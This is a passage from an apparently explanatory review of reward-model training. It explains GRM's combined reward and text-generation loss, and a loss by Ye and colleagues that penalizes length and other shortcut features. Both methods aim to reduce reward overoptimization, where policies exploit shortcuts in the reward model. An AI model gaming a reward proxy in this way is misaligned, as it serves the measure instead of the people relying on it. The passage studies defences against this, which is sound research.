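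The method in the last row is the paper's own, called GRM. It addresses the damage that the reward head's random starting weights can do to the pretrained hidden vectors early in training. GRM keeps the original output layer alongside the reward head and trains both on the same hidden vectors, using the loss

(1 − α) × reward loss + α × text-generation loss.

In this version, the text-generation loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the text of the preferred response. A weight change that helps the model predict preferences but damages its ability to write therefore increases this loss.

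GRM improved accuracy by 1.1 points on the same source, 6.4 on HHH-Alignment and 2.2 on MT-Bench. HHH-Alignment has only about 220 comparisons, so chance can move each score by about 3 points, and the true gain there could be much smaller. The paper also reports that GRM reduced overoptimization in both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, as scored by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. GRM doesn't reduce the number of directions in which the weights can move, so its success suggests that what the update preserves matters more than its number of dimensions.

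Ye and colleagues target the shortcuts themselves. Their loss requires a larger score difference when two responses have similar shortcut features, such as equal length. Suppose the preferred response scores 1.2 higher and the loss requires an extra difference of 1. The loss is then 0.60 instead of 0.26, and the gradient is about twice as large. Training therefore gives more weight to comparisons between responses of similar length. A second term penalizes any correlation between the scores and each shortcut feature.

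They report consistently better accuracy on data from other sources, and policies that rely less on shortcuts. But the developer has to list the shortcuts in advance, so the method may miss one that nobody has noticed, such as the traces of a recruitment wave. The correlation penalty can also do harm where the feature matters, because some questions need a longer answer.
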